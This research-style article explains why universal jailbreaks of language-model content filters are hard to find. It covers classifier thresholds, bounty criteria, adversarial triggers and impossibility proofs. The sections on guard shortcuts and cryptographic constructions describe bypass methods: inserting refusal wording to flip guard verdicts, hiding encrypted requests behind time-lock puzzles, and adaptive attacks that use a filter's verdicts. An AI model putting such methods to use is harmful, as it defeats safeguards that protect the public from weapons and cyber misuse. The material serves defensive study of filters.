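# Universal bypasses of language model content filters, and why they are hard to find

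## How a universal bypass differs from a single jailbreak

A content filter works beside or inside a large language model and blocks requests for hazardous information, or the answers to them. Developers focus mostly on a few areas where a detailed answer could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets a hazardous answer despite the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a few work on nearly every question in a subject, which nearly disables the safeguards.

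Claims about a filter's strength often depend on this difference. It can be true both that someone has jailbroken a model and that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for it.

### How a filter decides

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline hazardous requests. A content filter is a separate layer that checks the request (an input filter) or the answer (an output filter). A filter that is itself a trained model is usually called a classifier. Refusal training and filters can fail separately. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing Claude Fable 5, the company's newly released model, past its conversational refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run independently of the model.

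*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's content filter. After each token of the answer, an output classifier computes a score, which estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The answer streams to the user until the score exceeds a threshold, and then it stops permanently. A successful jailbreak therefore has to keep the score from exceeding the threshold at any token. It also has to get the request past an input classifier, which has its own threshold.

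No setting of θ removes both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous answers but also blocks more harmless ones, such as help with chemistry homework, and raising it does the reverse. Overblocking shows up in the refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the filter blocks. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype mainly for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the system it guarded blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The later version also had better training data and covered only chemical weapons, so the difference between the two can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

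The team chose those thresholds by testing combinations for the input and output classifiers. It kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while holding false alarms under fixed caps. One cap allowed at most an extra 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the "safety margin" compared with earlier models. This margin is the band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. A robustness figure therefore means little without the refusal rate, since a filter could stop every jailbreak by blocking every request.

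### Prompts in rows, requests in columns

This table uses invented results to show how a narrow bypass differs from a broad one. Each row is a candidate prompt or strategy, each column is a different hazardous request, and "yes" means the attempt obtained a harmful answer.

| Candidate | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Request 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
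| Prompt B | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Prompt C | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Prompt D | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Strategy E, reworded for each request | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| String F, added unchanged to each request | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Prompts A to D are isolated jailbreaks. Each gets a hazardous answer to one or a few requests and has not been shown to work on the others. Strategy E is a universal jailbreak, a reusable strategy that works on most or all of the hazardous requests in a domain. String F is a trigger, a fixed string of tokens or a fixed pattern that changes the behaviour of a model or filter when added to many different requests. A trigger that someone deliberately introduced during training is called a planted trigger, or backdoor.

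Not everyone separates E from F. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same additional text works across many requests, which describes F. Sharma and colleagues speak of a prompting approach that may be automated, which also covers E because the reusable part can be a procedure for writing prompts that share no wording.

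Together, prompts A to D fill every column, so someone who has all four can get those six answers. But that person had to find four separate prompts and work out which one fits each request, and has no reason to expect them to work on a seventh. Strategy E will probably work on the seventh request too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, as opposed to a one-off toxic output. A dangerous technical project involves many questions, so developers defend against universal jailbreaks first.

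OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered more for a universal bypass than for a set of separate jailbreaks. The reward was $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten using several prompts.

A simple calculation shows how much harder a universal bypass can be to find than a single jailbreak. Suppose there are 100 candidate prompts and 10 requests, and each prompt has an independent 5% chance of working on each request.

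- The chance that at least one prompt works on a given request is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.
- The chance that all ten requests fall to some prompt or other is 0.994^10, or about 94%.
- The chance that a given prompt works on at least 8 of the 10 requests is the sum of C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k) for k = 8, 9 and 10. That comes to about 1.6 in a billion.

On these assumptions, 100 mediocre prompts together almost certainly yield a complete set of harmful answers, but the chance that any of them is broad is about one in six million. Finding a broad one would take about 600 million prompts on average.

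If the successes aren't independent, the same 5% average can arise when 95 of the 100 prompts fail on every request and the other five succeed on every request. This table has 50 successes in its 1,000 cells, as many as the independent table has on average, and every column still contains successes. But it has five universal jailbreaks, while the independent table had essentially no chance of containing one. The attack success rate, the share of hazardous requests on which an attempt obtains a harmful answer, is 5% in both tables when averaged over all the prompts, so that average doesn't show whether any prompt works on every request.

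In practice, a jailbreak's successes on different requests are correlated. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard test by the research organisation FAR.AI, ran 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, assembled at random from known techniques, against several models. Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of them were universal in at least one of five misuse domains, meaning they succeeded on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of a candidate reaching 54 in a given domain would be roughly 1 in 80,000, and the whole experiment would have had about a 6% chance of finding even one universal jailbreak.

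The cost estimates that Timm and colleagues publish suggest that correlation produced the 63, although a higher success rate in every cell could do so without any correlation. In the four domains where they found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, the estimates imply that only about one candidate in ten would pass a first screen requiring four successes on eight requests. If each request independently had an even chance of success, nearly two in three would pass. So most candidates failed on almost every request, and a few succeeded on almost all of them.

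A systematic weakness is a correlation of this kind, in which some feature of the prompt lowers the filter's score, or weakens the model's refusal, on many requests at once. Several full rows can reflect the same weakness, because all the candidates were made from the same 67 building blocks. Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates when they estimate costs, since ten small variations on one technique amount to one idea.

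Successes also cluster by request, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. In the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues ran (red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses), only four reports succeeded on the most resistant of ten questions, against more than 30 on the easiest. Easy questions raise every jailbreak's score, so a tester who chooses them will find seemingly universal jailbreaks that would turn out to be ordinary prompts on a harder set.

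Jailbreaks can also reach many requests in combination, even when none of them is broad. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested variants of known jailbreaks on small open models. Together, the variants always reached clearly more requests than the best single one, and in one case more than twice as many. A defender who blocks only the broadest jailbreak can therefore leave most requests reachable through the others.

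### What counts as universal

Testers agree that a universal jailbreak must work on most of the queries tested, but they set different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues require success on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, with highly detailed and specific answers. Anthropic's sequel, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), restates this as a majority of target queries. FAR.AI sets a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires success on every item in a short list.

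| | Requests tested | Needed to count | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Cunningham and colleagues) | eight target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | a majority, by the stated definition | an answer counts if it scores at least half of what a model without safeguards scores |
| FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) | 72 in each of five domains | 75% in at least one domain | the answer must comply, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the listed harmful elements |
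| GPT-5.5 bounty (OpenAI) | five biology safety questions | all five | one prompt, a clean chat, no moderation triggered |

The number of universal jailbreaks depends on which definition one applies. In tests of Anthropic's older filter, Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, which they call high-risk vulnerabilities. All 13 got at least six answers, or 75%, so they would count as universal under either FAR.AI's percentage threshold or a majority rule. Only four got all eight answers and would count under a rule that requires every question to be answered.

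When Cunningham and colleagues report results, they call an attack "universal" only if it got answers to every question. Their headline claim about their newest filter is that no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This claim is weaker than their definition would suggest, since it would still be true if an attack got such answers to seven of the eight.

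Whether a perfect score on a short list is harder to get than a partial score on a long one depends on how often a strategy works. If a strategy has an independent 60% chance of success on each request, it answers a majority of eight questions about 59% of the time, all five of OpenAI's about 8% of the time, and at least 54 out of 72 less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 90%, the strategy almost always meets FAR.AI's threshold of 54 out of 72, but it misses at least one of the five questions about 40% of the time. Long lists measure more precisely how broadly a strategy works. On a short list that allows no misses, a broad strategy can fail through bad luck on one question.

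Testers also hold back some requests while developing and selecting candidates, so they can check whether a candidate generalises. Timm and colleagues screened each candidate on eight requests per domain, then on 24 new ones, and required a success rate of at least 50% in both rounds. They ran the survivors on the full set of 72. A candidate that works on 30% of requests passes the eight-request screen by luck about one time in five. It passes the 24-request round about 3% of the time and has practically no chance of reaching 75% on the full set.

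Grading errors also affect which strategies meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold. On a hand-labelled sample, its automated graders missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. If misses at that rate were spread evenly across requests, a strategy that always worked would score about 76%, and one that worked 90% of the time would usually fall short. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, the threshold is likely stricter than it sounds, and FAR.AI's counts are more likely too low than too high.

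OpenAI's extra conditions, a clean chat and no triggered moderation, also narrow what counts as a universal jailbreak. A clean chat is a new conversation, with no earlier messages that could influence the model's answers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that July, asked for ten answers from a clean chat and did not mention moderation. The GPT-5 bounty had added the moderation condition by September, so a prompt that got every answer but triggered moderation would have met the July wording but not the September one.

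In June 2026, whether a jailbreak was universal became an issue in a regulatory dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. According to CNAS, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off all public access. In a June statement, the company said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that no tester had yet found a jailbreak that "very broadly" bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. That position served Anthropic's interests in the dispute, and "very broadly" is a looser standard than any in the table.

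Both sides of the argument might have been clearer if they had used a scale instead of asking only whether a jailbreak was universal. CNAS proposes three levels: a jailbreak that works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one domain, or for many prompts across several domains. Anthropic published a draft severity framework after Fable 5 became available again. It scores breadth and three other factors, including how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but its overall rating can still go up if the output is dangerous enough by itself. Anthropic's example of such an output is a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

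## Why one pattern can deceive a filter on many requests

A systematic weakness lets one pattern lower a filter's score on many requests. It is easiest to see in a linear filter, which only adds up evidence.

### A linear filter

A linear filter turns a request into a list of numbers, x, such as how often each word occurs. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w · x + b

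Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Features with positive weights count as evidence of a hazard, and those with negative weights as evidence of harmlessness. The margin is how far a blocked request's score lies above the filter's threshold.

Suppose that adding the same pattern to any request changes x by δ. The new score is w · (x + δ) + b, which is the old score plus w · δ. Since w · δ doesn't depend on x, the pattern changes every score by the same amount. A request gets past the filter if the pattern lowers its score by more than its margin. If five requests have margins of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, lowering their scores by 3.5 gets three of them past the filter, and lowering them by 5.5 gets all five past.

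The developer could lower the threshold by 2. The margins would then be 3 to 7, and only one of the five requests would pass, but the filter would raise more false alarms.

Most real filters are neural networks, in which the same words can affect the score strongly in one context and hardly at all in another. The table compares a constant shift with two invented sets of uneven shifts, all with an average of 3.5.

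| Margin | Constant shift | Uneven shifts, case A | Uneven shifts, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5, passes | 6, passes | 1.5, passes |
| 2 | 3.5, passes | 1, blocked | 2.5, passes |
| 3 | 3.5, passes | 6, passes | 3.5, passes |
| 4 | 3.5, blocked | 1, blocked | 4.5, passes |
| 5 | 3.5, blocked | 3.5, blocked | 5.5, passes |

Context can therefore make a pattern work on fewer requests or on more. Either way, an attacker who succeeds on three requests can no longer predict from them which others will pass.

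Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how constant such a shift is, although they studied a model's own refusals and not a filter. They added 24 words associated with harm to each of 96 prompts, and compared the model's internal state with its state after a neutral word. About 30% of the shift (measured by squared length) was common to all prompts and words, 15% depended on the word alone, 32% on the prompt alone, and the remaining 23% or so on the particular combination of word and prompt. So for any one word, a little under half of the effect was the same on every prompt, whereas in a linear filter all of it would be.

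A second filter with different weights is another obstacle. Suppose two filters score the same two features, the first with weights (2, 1) and the second with weights (1, 2). A pattern that changes the features by (−3, 2.5) lowers the first score by 3.5 but raises the second by 2, so a request that gets past the first filter this way is more likely to fail at the second. The pattern (−1, −1.5) lowers the first score by 3.5 and the second by 4. A pattern that lowers both scores always exists for two linear filters, unless their weights point in exactly opposite directions. But it may not correspond to any text that a person could write, and it must leave the request clear enough for the model to answer. The benefit of a second filter depends on how often both filters err on the same requests, which Anthropic has measured for its newer system.

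### Universal perturbations and text triggers

Researchers first found this problem in image classifiers, where small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this happens mainly because the networks behave almost linearly, and that this also explains why the same altered images fool networks with different designs and training data.

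Each of those changes was specific to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single faint pattern could work on most images. They computed patterns for six networks and tested them on 50,000 images not used to compute them. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the label of 78% to 94% of the images. One network was fooled on 85% of images by its pattern, but on only 10% by random patterns of the same size.

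They explain this by the geometry of the boundary between classes. A two-class linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the shortest way across it is in the same direction from every image. In the network they examined, the direction of the shortest way across varied between images, but these directions were concentrated in a small part of the available space. A random pattern from that part fooled the network on 38% of images.

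Universal patterns also worked on networks they were not computed for, and retraining did not stop them. The pattern computed for a network called VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the images. After the team retrained another network on images containing universal patterns, a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%, and a second round of retraining did not reduce the rate further. Each network had many universal patterns that barely resembled one another, so training against a few of them left others that still worked.

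*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the near-linear account's central assumption, that a network is linear in the region between an image and its altered version. The altered images lay across many linear regions, and the network was more non-linear in their direction than in random ones. This undermines Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but not the existence of universal patterns, because a pattern only needs to push most scores far enough in the same direction, even if by different amounts.

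Text is harder to alter than an image, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues found short triggers for several kinds of language model. One test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, three models were right about 90% of the time. Adding any one of five words reduced each model's accuracy on these pairs to 2% or less, even for a model that wasn't used to find the words.

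For SNLI, the cause was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right label in the training data without being a reason for it. The trigger words appeared unusually often with a particular label in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by picking words from the dataset's statistics alone, and those words worked nearly as well.

Two of their other results show that shortcuts aren't the whole explanation. Triggers lowered accuracy on contradictory pairs by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. The team suspected that the models recognised agreement by the number of words the two sentences share. That is also a shortcut, but no fixed word can increase the overlap in every pair. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, triggers forced a chosen wrong answer nearly half the time for three of four question types. Triggers built from word statistics were barely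 better on this dataset than inserting the wrong answer alone. Shuffling a trigger's words also usually weakened it, which couldn't happen in a linear filter that only counts words.

### Shortcuts in safety filters

Safety classifiers learn shortcuts too. *InjecGuard* (2024) reported that filters against prompt injection (hostile instructions in the text that a model processes) had learned to label text "malicious" just because it contained certain words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in models with extra training against such attacks. One of these models refused 6% of harmless general-knowledge questions when they came first in a prompt, but 90% when they came second. Without the extra training, the same model refused 4% of the questions that came second.

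A filter's design seems to affect how strongly it reacts to surface features. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) fed prompts, a tenth at a time, to several guard models (classifiers that developers place beside a language model). Scores from conventional guards often jumped as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, while the score from the paper's own guard rose more smoothly.

These shortcuts mostly cause false alarms, but a bypass needs a shortcut that lowers the score. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found one when they audited WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards. The dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard that learns from this data may treat the wording of a refusal as proof that an answer is safe, even if the answer also contains harmful material.

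To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted such wording into harmful answers and changed nothing else. WildGuard, a guard trained on that dataset, had caught 67% of the harmful answers. With the added wording, it changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of all the harmful answers, more than half of those it had caught. Irrelevant control sentences changed the verdict on fewer than 1%. These figures measure a weakness in the guard, not the success of a jailbreak, because an attacker would still have to get a model to produce such an answer.

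The results also allow a rough test of the linear picture. If each of the three cues Feng and colleagues used lowered every score by a constant amount, any answer that got through with a weaker cue would also get through with the strongest, so all three together would get no more answers through than the strongest alone. WildGuard fit this prediction, with 38% of its verdicts changed in both cases. The strongest cue changed 12% of GuardReasoner-8B's verdicts and all three together changed 16%, which suggests that the cues' effects depended on the answer. Noise may account for part of that gap, because the control sentences changed nearly 6% of this guard's verdicts.

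The shortcut affects some guards more than others, and developers can reduce its effect. It appeared in guards from Meta and Alibaba whose training data is not public, and smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. But two guards trained on more varied examples of safe answers changed only about 5% of their verdicts, close to their rates for the control sentences. Feng and colleagues also reduced the average rate of changed verdicts in seven guards from 16% to 3% by suppressing a small number of internal components. But developers have to find the shortcut before they can make this kind of repair.

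### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers have asked whether any filter could avoid such weaknesses. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a filter can't reliably judge text by its meaning.

One argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless the set contains all behaviours or none. A filter that must judge code by what it does would have to solve this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and length.

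Their other argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to reverse it. It also assumes that any version of a forbidden text that the recipient can decode is forbidden too. Suppose that a filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Some transformation turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, so the permitted output might be the forbidden text in disguise, and the filter ought to forbid it. The same applies to every permitted output, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or forbid everything.

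The conclusion is extreme because the argument's assumptions are extreme. Almost any text could be a coded message to somebody, so a filter that must rule out that possibility has to block everything. The argument also applies only to filters that see just the output. For filters that see the request, Glukhov and colleagues rely instead on the argument about programs.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take a different route, through cryptography. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The best-known one requires the solver to compute

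r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Without knowing the primes, the solver is believed to need about t squarings, one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who chose the primes can get the answer quickly.

The proof constructs a model and a way of writing prompts for it:

1. An ordinary prompt generator makes random choices among plausible words.
2. The attacker replaces those random choices with an encrypted harmful request. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary.
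3. The solution to a time-lock puzzle, also hidden in the prompt, unlocks the request.
4. The model recovers the hidden data, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters, but they need further assumptions. In the table, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, which is the usual technical definition.

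| Result | What it assumes | Filters it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | unlimited memory and length | any filter that must judge every program correctly by its behaviour |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on outputs | a model that can apply any reversible transformation, and a user who may know the inverse | any output filter that judges by meaning and permits some texts but not others |
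| Ball and colleagues, main theorem | time-lock puzzles, and a model that solves them and obeys the hidden request | prompt filters much faster than the model |
| Ball and colleagues, on cooperating models | standard encryption, and a model that shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key | all efficient prompt filters that lack the secret |
| Ball and colleagues, on outputs | time-lock puzzles, and a specially constructed definition of harm | all efficient output filters, even ones that run longer than the model |

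Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. If a hidden watermark can survive a given kind of editing, so can a hidden request.

### From a proof to a usable bypass

The main theorem is that a model exists for which fast prompt filters fail, not that they fail for every model or for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that security flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't make an ordinary language model likely to solve a hidden puzzle and obey what it finds.

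Nor do the proofs establish that a short trigger exists. The prompts in Ball and colleagues' construction have to look like fresh, innocent text, and a fixed string common to all of them would give a filter something to recognise. The construction is closer to a reusable strategy that writes a new prompt each time. (A model's trainer could in theory plant a fixed trigger that no efficient test would detect, but that requires control of the training.)

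On the model that Ball and colleagues construct, the strategy works for any harmful request, because the attacker can encrypt whatever they like. But their theorem doesn't establish how many requests a bypass would cover on a real model. Rice's theorem establishes even less about coverage, since it is consistent with a filter that misjudges one program in a billion and with one that misjudges half of them.

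A bypass can exist and still be very hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens. If a trillion of them were universal triggers, random guessing would still take about 10^35 attempts on average. Searches do much better than random guessing when they have information to guide them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues had full access to the models for which they computed their patterns, but someone who learns only whether a commercial filter blocked a request has far less information. Neither the impossibility proofs nor the early experiments measure how much effort a search takes under those conditions.

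Developers can also build filters that fall outside the proofs' assumptions. In the main construction, the model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises hazardous answers could still catch the reply. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about outputs covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, which they model by defining harm with a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve.

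The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activations. The model must decode a hidden request before answering it, and the decoded request might then be visible in those activations. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals. The main theorem also doesn't cover a slower filter with as much computing time as the model, since it could solve the puzzle itself. They object that such a filter would be as powerful as the model, and somebody would have to make sure it was safe. This objection is strongest when the model is untrusted, as their setting assumes. A developer who filters its own model to prevent misuse by outsiders has less reason to worry about it.

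A filter isn't necessarily robust just because an impossibility proof doesn't apply to it, and guarantees of robustness are so far narrow. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets a classifier's boundary so that it catches every harmful example in an observed dataset, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch new ones.

Filters that read a model's internal activations can learn shortcuts too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers of this kind, called activation probes, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets. The team then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocuous but kept the phrasing. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless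 prompts as malicious. When the team rephrased some of them, the probes correctly passed at least 83%, so the probes had been reacting largely to the phrasing.

Each of those probes was trained on only one malicious dataset and one harmless one, which makes shortcuts easy to learn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets and got a milder result. In a conventional test, where examples from every dataset appear in training, a probe gave a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when the test prompts came from datasets left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features that Fomin examined owed their predictive value to particular datasets. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap between the two tests.

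## Known jailbreaks tested against content filters

Many published jailbreak techniques have high reported success rates, some above 90%, but most of those rates come from tests on a language model alone, without a content filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the same techniques with a filter checking the request and the answer. Their study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

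### Ten techniques against six filters

The team tested ten jailbreak techniques on seven models, five with open weights and two commercial. The techniques came from five families: search algorithms that optimise a prompt, language models that write prompts for another model, disguised requests, requests recast as programming tasks, and conversations that escalate over several turns. The team used 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks, in ten categories such as physical harm, fraud and malware.

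Two of the six filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard, are classifiers for harmful content. Meta's PromptGuard and the InjecGuard filter look for manipulative prompts. GradSafe examines how a request would affect a language model's training gradients, so it can judge only the input. For the sixth filter, the team asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 whether a text was harmful.

Every filter except GradSafe checked the request and then the model's answer, and an attempt passed only if the filter missed it both times. Xin and colleagues argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if it gets past the filter and a judge, here GPT-4, finds the answer harmful. *SelfGrader* (2026) similarly counts an attempt as successful only if it gets past both the model and the filter.

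The main results, however, are pass rates that leave out the judge's verdict, so they include failed attempts that the filter let through. This table gives the pass rates for one open model, Vicuna-7B, with one technique from each of four families. It omits the multi-turn technique, which ran only on the commercial models. The first row shows how often each technique obtained a harmful answer with no filter.

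| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Search algorithm | Model-written prompts | Disguised requests | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | – | 98% | 88% | 85% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 0% | 34% | 35% | 81% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 0% | 58% | 8% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 41% | 14% | 99% | 100% |
| o3 | 14% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
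| PromptGuard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The programming technique passed OpenAI's filter 81% of the time, but it obtained harmful answers only 12% of the time without a filter, so its success rate against the model and filter together can't exceed 12%. For the model-written prompts, the combined success rate must lie between 22% and 34%, far below the 88% measured on the model alone. A success rate measured without a filter can therefore greatly overstate how well a technique works against a deployed system that has one.

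Checking both requests and answers helps less than the separate catch rates suggest. OpenAI's filter caught 41% of the disguised requests and 58% of the answers to them. If its misses at the two stages were independent, about 25% of attempts would have passed both checks, but 35% did. Some of these were probably failed attempts whose answers contained nothing for the filter to catch. The rest suggest that disguising a request can also make the answer harder to recognise.

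The study's main finding is that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. PromptGuard makes this finding almost trivial, because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The o3 results are better evidence, because o3 let through at most 9% of attempts for any technique on any model. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per sample, compared with 0.03 seconds for LlamaGuard.

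An operator has to choose a filter before knowing which technique an attacker will use. GradSafe would stop most of the model-written prompts in the table but almost none of the disguised requests, and InjecGuard would do roughly the reverse. Running several filters together would close some of these gaps but cause more false alarms. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their errors overlap.

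The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used a different set of harmless prompts and reported false-alarm rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's filter and 0.6% for PromptGuard. PromptGuard's rates in the two papers may also differ so much partly because Xin and colleagues counted its "injection" label as a detection along with its "jailbreak" label.

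A few of the published figures contradict each other, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. In the GPT-4o results, for example, PromptGuard is reported to catch 99% of one technique's requests at the input but to let 29% of that technique's attempts pass.

### Why a fixed collection goes out of date

Most of the ten techniques were designed to overcome a model's refusals, without any particular filter in mind. Xin and colleagues ran a small test of an attack that takes the filter into account. With OpenAI's filter guarding an open model, Mistral-7B, one automated technique succeeded 28.4% of the time. A version that used the filter's verdicts succeeded 88.3% of the time, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The average number of rounds per attempt rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

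The team concludes that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but in this test the effort required rose by less than a factor of two, and most of the protection disappeared. Although the technique writes a new prompt for each request, a success rate of 88% would still come close to a universal jailbreak of this system under Sharma and colleagues' definition. The system was weak, with a general moderation service protecting a small model, so the result is poor evidence about filters built specifically for weapons questions.

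*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that accuracy fell substantially for every filter and suspects that some were trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

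Part of that fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. Young's totals give a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each filter caught. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those in the public set and about a third of those in the new set, so its decline is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth in both sets, even though its overall accuracy fell from 51% to 25%.

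Young also wrote the new prompts, and a reasonable filter might allow some of them, such as the paper's example question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

Jailbreaks that people copy from one another change more slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector weekly on its own outputs, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% while flagging only 0.1% of harmless requests.

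Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Results on an old collection of jailbreaks may therefore be a decent guide to how a filter handles users who paste in a popular one, but a poor guide to how it handles someone who studies the filter and tries to get around it.

### Learning from one example

A developer who finds a successful jailbreak can block that exact prompt, but the attacker can reword it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole jailbreak strategy from a single example.

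The researchers tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, each behind an input filter. The defence was given one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then summarised the example and wrote up to 1,000 variants of it, aimed at many different harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using these variants, and retraining the filter on them together with harmless prompts worked best.

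The team then tested the defences on requests that had not appeared in the examples, first with the same strategies and then with altered versions of those strategies. Retraining reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar strategies and more than 15 for the altered ones. Of every 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded before retraining, roughly 4 would still succeed with the familiar strategies and roughly 64 with the altered ones.

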